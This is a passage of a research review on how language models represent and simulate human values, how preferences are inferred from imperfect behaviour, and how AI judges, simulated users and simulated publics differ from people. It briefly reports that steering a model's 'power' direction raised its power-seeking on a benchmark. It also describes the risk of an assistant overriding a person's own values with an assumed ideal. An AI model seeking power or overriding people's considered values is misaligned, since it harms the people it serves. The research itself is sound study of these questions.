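The models also ranked the values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. The differences between the average ratings were less realistic. The table shows some of the averages from the value-anchor prompts, relative to each respondent's average rating of all the values.

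| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for those close to you | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Tolerance | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Protecting nature | −0.10 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| Pleasure | 0.23 | −0.31 | 0.04 | −0.51 |
| Power over others | −1.40 | −2.14 | −2.14 | −1.86 |

Spreading the anchors across all the values should have made the models' averages more equal, yet most of them are further from zero than people's averages. Careless answers could have pulled the human averages towards zero, but they can't explain why people rate pleasure above their own average while GPT-4 and Llama rate it below theirs. The models seem to favour the values that people would approve of in an assistant. Post-training is a plausible cause, but Rozen and colleagues did not test base models.

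### Reading the circle off the questionnaire

A program can recover much of the circle without simulating anyone. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, predicted the relations between the 19 values from the wording of the same 57 items. They kept opposite statements from looking similar by subtracting the average item vector from each item's vector. For example, two opposite items with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.80. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

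The best of five models predicted relations between values that correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, explaining 55 per cent of the variance. The resulting map was roughly circular, although stimulation was closer to hedonism than it is in human data. The average alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for people.

Pellert and colleagues describe this performance as at least on par with human data. That is true of alpha, but the questionnaire's designers wrote the three items for each value to express the same thing, so the 55 per cent better indicates how much of the circle is in the items' wording.

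The wording of the items also helps explain why some human scores are unreliable. For humility, the alpha predicted from wording was 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 measured in people. The three humility items apparently differ in meaning, so people may have good reason to answer them differently. Correcting human correlations for unreliability would treat those differences as random error.

As with other questionnaires, a model could therefore match people's answers just by understanding the items, which make it clear that forming your own views may conflict with never annoying anyone. A model could also have learned to match them from Schwartz's theory, since both the theory and the questionnaire are available online. Pellert and colleagues doubt that memorization matters much, because they did not tell the models what they were looking for. But a model that had read about the theory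 might still represent self-direction and stimulation as similar.

The circle still describes a real pattern in people's values. Someone could value both independence and obedience, but people who care most about one tend to care less about the other. To show that a model has learned this pattern from people, researchers need pairs of values for which human answers differ from what the wording of the questions would suggest. Stimulation and hedonism may be one such pair. Rozen and colleagues released some of their simulated answers, so others could check whether those answers follow the wording or the human data.

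### Value directions inside a model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the circle in models' internal activations, using a method similar to Geng and colleagues' trait directions. They had models, mainly a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant, reply to real users' requests with and without an instruction to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged which replies expressed the value. They compared those replies with the rest to get a direction for each value in each condition, then extracted what each value's two directions had in common.

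The ten shared directions formed a pattern similar to Schwartz's circle. When the researchers grouped the values into the theory's four broad domains, such as openness to change, the match with the circle had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. The match for all ten values was better than chance.

Han and colleagues also showed that the directions affect the model's behaviour, which Geng and colleagues had not tested for traits. When they added a value's direction, taken from replies without the instruction, to Qwen's activations, the model's score for that value on a six-point questionnaire rose by an average of 1.86 points in English. Adding the direction for power also increased power-seeking on a separate benchmark, while adding the one for benevolence reduced it.

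However, the labels may have introduced some of the circular pattern. If GPT-4o-mini often judged that the same reply expressed both self-direction and stimulation, the two directions would be similar for that reason alone. Han and colleagues also compared the directions with Schwartz's ideal circle, not with human data. Their study is good evidence that Qwen represents values roughly as the theory describes, but it can't show whether Qwen learned this from the theory or from people.

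### The morals people and models draw from stories

Free writing can reveal concerns that Schwartz's theory leaves out, whereas a questionnaire based on the theory can't, because every item belongs to one of the theory's values. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and translated each into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392. Both models then judged which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed, if any.

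| Morals with none of the ten values | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| According to GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| According to Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% |

People wrote morals such as "Fate takes strange paths" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy", which are hard to assign to any of the ten values. The models tended to state explicit principles. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its morals for 12 of the 14 languages. Values that were already common in people's morals were also more common in the models' morals. According to GPT-4o's labels, security appeared in 17 per cent of people's morals and 45 per cent of GPT-4o's, while hedonism appeared in 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

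This is direct evidence that the models' writing fits the theory better than people's writing does. Neither random error in questionnaire answers nor the wording of the items can explain the gap, because nobody filled in a questionnaire.

One objection is that models did the labelling and might recognize values more easily in writing like their own. The gap was in the same direction whether GPT-4o or Gemini did the labelling, and the two agreed on 85 per cent of individual labels. But the gap was 33 percentage points with GPT-4o and less than 5 with Gemini. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) provides some evidence that models can identify values. On 1,000 Russian texts, people chose the same value as the models 78 per cent of the time and the same value as each other 62 per cent of the time. However, they had to choose one of Schwartz's ten values, so the study doesn't show whether models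 can tell when a text expresses none of them. A better check would be for people to label Wu and Piper's morals without knowing who wrote them.

A more serious problem is that the instructions differed. Wu and Piper told the models that a moral should reflect "values that are important and widely accepted in your culture", but asked people only for the story's central lesson. The models may have expressed more values because Wu and Piper asked them to.

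Wu and Piper also replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they closely resembled AI-generated ones. That could have widened the gap, but not by much. Even if every discarded moral had expressed a value, about 32 per cent of the human morals would have expressed none, instead of 35.9 per cent.

The models could show this better fit without having learned Schwartz's theory. GPT-4o labelled about 64 per cent of people's morals as expressing at least one value, so a model that always gave the most typical kind of moral would express one nearly every time. The two models' morals do seem typical, because they were more similar to individual people's morals than people's morals in the same language were to each other. Post-training may also have contributed, since readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison.

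### Value structures that differ from the human one

Models' values look less human when researchers study what the models themselves endorse. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered tightly outside the range of human profiles. Most differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of any national group. These results describe the values that assistants express, which may differ from what they have learned about how people's values vary.

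In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a set of values from models' writing. They gave 33 models 21 profile prompts each, adapted from Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, and measured the values in the replies. The analysis produced five factors, which they named social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

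The five factors fitted the models' replies better than Schwartz's values did on most measures, but neither system fitted well. On one common index, for which researchers usually want at least 0.90, the five factors scored 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four domains and 0.23 for his ten values. Schwartz's system did slightly better on another index. The method of comparison also gave the five factors an advantage, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the same data but assigned values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

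Despite its unfamiliar labels, the new structure resembles Schwartz's in that its factors form a rough circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, much as stimulation is opposite conformity in his. Rationality has no obvious equivalent among his ten values, but AI assistants could plausibly differ in it.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task, called a Q-sort. The 35 human participants sorted 140 statements about values into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with 8 at each end and 28 in the middle, so participants couldn't give every appealing statement a high priority. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns.

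The human sorts revealed three viewpoints. The largest, which Zheng and colleagues called "Empathic Protection", best described 22 of the participants. They used the three viewpoints to map how the statements relate to each other, and made a similar map from each model's repeated rankings. The models' maps matched the human one weakly, with GPT-5.1 scoring highest at 0.37 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

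But the human map shows how 35 people differ, while each model's map shows how its answers change when it repeats the task. There is little reason to expect those changes to resemble differences between people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated rankings were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.997 at the least random setting, but its map scored only 0.07 against the human one. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, which left no variation to map. A fairer comparison would require the models to sort the statements as 35 different people.

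The models' average rankings avoid this problem, but they too had little in common with the human viewpoints, correlating with them at no higher than 0.33. Unstable rankings could be part of the reason. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, the new average ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at another. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the square-root rule limits GPT-5.1's correlation with any human viewpoint to roughly 0.3 or 0.55, even if its values match that viewpoint exactly.

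## Inferring what people value with a mistaken model of people

People report their values in Schwartz's questionnaire, but an AI system that helps people will often have to infer them from what people do. People do many things they regret, so the system needs a model of how they make mistakes, and the same behaviour can imply opposite values under different models.

### Snack or fruit

The usual model of error is the noisy-choice formula that psychologists apply to choices like those between bags of candy, here with one more number, β:

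probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(βu).

Here u is the option's value to the person, exp(x) means e to the power x, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The person chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the most valuable option when β is very large.

Suppose a canteen offers someone a snack or a piece of fruit every day, and they take the snack 80 per cent of the time. They are four times as likely to take the snack as the fruit, so with β = 1,

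value of snack − value of fruit = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

But this treats every error as random. Suppose that the sight of the snack adds 2 to its pull without making it any more valuable to the person. Then

value of snack + 2 − value of fruit = 1.39,

and the person values the fruit more, by 0.61.

The inferred preference also depends on the size of the temptation. The person prefers the fruit if temptation adds more than 1.39 to the snack's appeal, and the snack if it adds less. So a language model with a rough folk theory of temptation could be right that snacks tempt people and still be wrong about what this person wants.

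Watching more lunches wouldn't settle the question. Knowing that the person picks fruit when ordering a week ahead would help, but only if we assume that choices made in advance reflect people's values better than those made on the spot.

### What behaviour and simplicity leave open

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains the person's rationality and biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any set of values.

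Some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are very simple, so preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. One absurd explanation is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that they value only doing exactly what they do, and always succeed. A program for either explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour.

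Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite, because the two explanations can differ by only two minus signs. In the canteen, the person takes the snack 80 per cent of the time if β is 1 and the snack is worth 1.39 more than the fruit. They do the same if β is −1 and the snack is worth 1.39 less, which would mean they tend to pick the worse option.

The argument works only if the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture. A realistic explanation would have to specify how strong every bias is, and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about.

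This is the weakest step in the argument. The realistic account is surely long, but so is any program that reproduces human behaviour, and the step depends on whether a shorter program could do it without separate values and errors. If the brain contains something like values and biases, the shortest program might contain them too. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that merely lists every event, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

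The comparison with physics is imperfect, though, because physical theories clearly separate laws from starting conditions, while nobody knows whether the brain contains anything that corresponds to a reward function. Even if we had the shortest program for predicting a person, we might not be able to tell which of its parts are values and which are errors. We can predict the person without that distinction, but we need it to help them choose better. The conjecture is unproven, but Mindermann and Armstrong seem right that inferring values requires an assumption that behaviour doesn't supply.

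They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind. Much of folk theory consists of these assumptions. One is that someone who says "I shouldn't have eaten that" was probably tempted. Text is full of such remarks, so a language model could learn the assumptions from people's judgements instead of deriving them from behaviour. Folk theory could be indispensable for inferring what people value, even though it may distort a simulated survey.

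### Treating mistakes as preferences

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested how well a program infers values from simulated people with known flaws. Wrongly assuming that their errors were random harmed the inferences far more than the errors themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes random error infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

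It is less clear how accurate the model of people has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred values. But under an assumption about the shape of people's choice probabilities, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better estimates of their values.

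GPT-4o tends to predict that people will choose the option with the highest expected value, which is a mistake of this kind. An assistant that assumed people were this rational would conclude that someone who scrolls through videos until 2 a.m. prefers videos to sleep, and might recommend more videos.

### AI judges in place of human raters

Developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model, the noisy-choice formula for two options, to convert raters' preferences between two answers into values. The rater is increasingly another language model.

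AI judges can agree with each other much more than people do. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people and models compared answers on qualities such as tone and fit with the user's work. Excluding ties, two models agreed 91.7 per cent of the time, and two people agreed 58.0 per cent of the time. A person and a model agreed 58.9 per cent of the time, so one AI judge predicted a person's view about as well as another person did. But a panel of ten AI judges would not replace a panel of ten people, because the AI judges would differ from each other much less.

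The lack of variety would also distort the values that developers infer. Two random people agree 58 per cent of the time if opinion is split 70 to 30, and about 92 per cent of the time if it is split 96 to 4. The noisy-choice formula with β = 1 turns these splits into differences in value of

ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 and ln(96/4) ≈ 3.18.

A mild majority preference would look almost four times as strong as it is. If the more popular answer had a drawback worth 2, such as lower accuracy, the drawback would outweigh the preference according to people but not according to the AI judges.

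The figures for people are very uncertain because the sample was small and agreement varied widely. When raters gave an overall preference on simpler prompts, people agreed with each other at least as often as the models did (94.4 per cent compared with 90.9 per cent).

Some apparent errors by AI judges also reflect real ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. A model can therefore help identify contentious cases, even if it understates how contentious they are. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models' judgements do compress human disagreement.

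Uniform judgements are desirable when the aim is to apply a rule, but not when it is to find out what people want. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models that read the same written definitions of harmful content reached unanimous verdicts more often than three people did.

### Simulated users

Developers also test assistants on simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic these customers are by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people who took the customer's role in 165 airline and shopping tasks. Every conversation used the same customer-service agent. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o.

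| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained. GPT-5.1 also rated the service more favourably than people did. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale's length, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

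These errors more plausibly come from post-training, since the simulated customers resemble well-trained assistants. Folk theory is an unlikely source because everyone knows that customers can be curt and angry. The human participants were playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

Simulated users can also hide differences between groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people from four countries do similar shopping tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with people by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer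 who tested only on simulated users would not have noticed that the agent succeeded less often with the second group.

Some of the measured gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and tasks with no successes would probably have had some in further runs. That could explain part of the 30.8 per cent success rate with people on those tasks. It can't explain the difference between the dialects, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated runs.

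Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulating the user with a different Claude model changed the agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. *MatrAIx* (2026), which describes a very large simulator of this kind, warns that a good result is ambiguous when the same model simulates the user and runs the system under test. It recommends treating simulated results about people as hypotheses.

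Simulated users are also becoming a source of training data. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), for example, uses them to teach assistants when to offer help. If those users are as patient as the ones in Zhou and colleagues' study, an assistant could learn to interrupt more often than real people would like.

### Simulated publics

*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes proposals to use language models as "proxy citizens" that would represent people's preferences in civic decisions. A government could then test a policy on a simulated public before consulting real people.

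*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in South Korea by asking 640 simulated citizens eight questions about environmental and family policy. (This is a different team from the one that compared role-play with direct descriptions of opinion.) For the main model, support within demographic groups differed from national surveys by an average of 29 points. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people from the same demographic group picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people.

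In 110 comparisons where one survey group was more favourable than another, the simulation matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. This is worse than the exaggerated group differences in simulated American polls, because scaling the differences down would not correct their direction.

Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, using 498 simulated members based on real survey respondents. After three days of expert presentations and discussion, 59.2 per cent of the real panel members who took a side favoured resuming construction. In all six simulations, most simulated members ended up in favour of halting it. They changed their minds about as much when they couldn't see each other's arguments, so their debate had little effect.

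Every model correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, but their role-play failed to reflect it, as happens in many simulated polls. The test was demanding, since each simulated member was given only five background facts and the discussion was much shorter than the real panel's.

A simulation that gets the direction of a group difference right can still lead to bad policy if it exaggerates the size. Suppose that 55 per cent of older people prefer to use government services in person, but a simulation puts the figure at 80 per cent. A government that offered them services only in person would expect to displease 20 per cent of them but would displease 45 per cent. Hullman and colleagues describe research by Wang and others in which models' answers on behalf of a social group were closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. We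 would expect this from a model that had learned outsiders' beliefs about the group.

Simulated publics may be better at suggesting what arguments people will make than at estimating how many people hold each opinion. *Augur* (2026) reports that simulated reactions to product and policy changes anticipated the substance of the real ones. However, AI judges made the comparison, and they may miss the same things as the simulation. Jang and colleagues also consider simulations promising for finding arguments, but they had no data on real people's arguments to test this.

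If a policy is never adopted, there will be no real reactions to compare with the simulated ones. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) raises this problem and proposes that the people a simulation represents should help design it, check it against their own experience and be able to contest it.

Developers could also ask a simulated public how an AI model should behave, but the answers might mostly repeat what the developers already believe. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that when Anthropic consulted about 1,000 real people in 2023, only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own. An assistant trained on the company's principles would probably be a poor source for the principles that didn't overlap. Researchers could test this with the data that *PRISM-X* (2026) describes, in which 1,500 people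 from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how they want AI to behave.

### When people might want an idealized picture

Copying people's behaviour isn't always the goal. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) distinguishes between matching human behaviour and achieving better results than people do. Few of us would want an assistant to copy a tired customer's irritability or the average gambler's mistakes about probability. The person in the canteen may want help choosing fruit, and an assistant that had only learned to offer snacks would let them down. When people say what they want from an assistant, they probably mean something closer to what they would endorse on reflection than to how they behave.

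Folk theories, accurate or not, also help people understand each other. Someone who says "I was weak last night" expects the listener to know that they ate the cake and wish they hadn't. An assistant with a better theory of appetite but no grasp of the folk theory would misunderstand them.

These are good reasons for an assistant to know people's ideals, but they don't justify being wrong about how people behave. An assistant that expected the person to choose fruit whenever both were available would be wrong four times out of five. To help, it would have to know how strong the temptation is, and it might suggest ordering in advance.

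The ideal also has to be one that the person would choose. Another person with the same lunch habits might decide, on reflection, that a daily snack is one of life's pleasures. An assistant that assumed everyone's considered preference was health would override this person's values while claiming to serve them. This is a real risk, because GPT-4 and Llama gave pleasure a lower priority than people do when the models simulated people's values. An ideal that comes from a textbook, or from training assistants to please raters, may not be one that anyone holds.

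Reflection doesn't always produce agreement either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. There may be no single idealized person whose values an assistant could safely adopt, in which case it would have to ask the people concerned and let them correct it.

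### Calibration on human data

The best-understood remedy is to combine a model's predictions with a smaller sample of real answers. The real answers are needed because even highly accurate predictions can bias an analysis. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which 90 per cent of a model's labels were correct, but using them in a regression still biased the result by about 30 per cent. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to a variable in the analysis, such as political affiliation.

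Calibration uses people's real answers to estimate the model's error and subtract it. For an average, one common version is

corrected average = people's average + λ × (model's average for new profiles − model's average for the people surveyed).

The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose 60 per cent of the people surveyed support a policy, but the model predicts 75 per cent for those people and 77 per cent for a much larger set of similar profiles. With λ = 1, the corrected figure is 60 + (77 − 75) = 62 per cent. The model's 15-point error cancels out if the surveyed people and the new profiles come from the same population.

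The gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14 per cent. With unlimited predictions and the best λ, n human answers are worth about

n / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the predictions and people's answers. The digital twins' correlation of about 0.2 would therefore add only 4 per cent. Large gains require much better predictions of individuals.

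AI judges can also learn to predict how opinion divides. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models to estimate what share of raters would prefer each answer. The training reduced the models' squared error by 18 to 51 per cent, but much of the improvement probably came from correcting overconfidence. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best training reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.076, while adjusting the original model's confidence with a single number reduced it to 0.084.

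The "raters" Li and colleagues used in this training were various personas played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judges learned to match a simulated public. The trained Gemma model agreed with a separate set of human judgements 73 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

Making simulated users more realistic has proved harder. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained to simulate people scored between 47 and 67. The best general model scored 76, and people compared with other people scored 93. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people.

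Calibrating a model on choices or ratings corrects its predictions of what people do, but not necessarily its estimates of what they value. In the canteen, it would correct a model that expected the person to take the snack 95 per cent of the time when the true rate is 80. It would not show whether temptation adds 1 or 2 to the snack's pull, and so whether the person would rather have the fruit. To find that out, researchers would need other evidence, such as choices made in advance or people's later opinions of their choices, and a reason to think this evidence reflects their values better.
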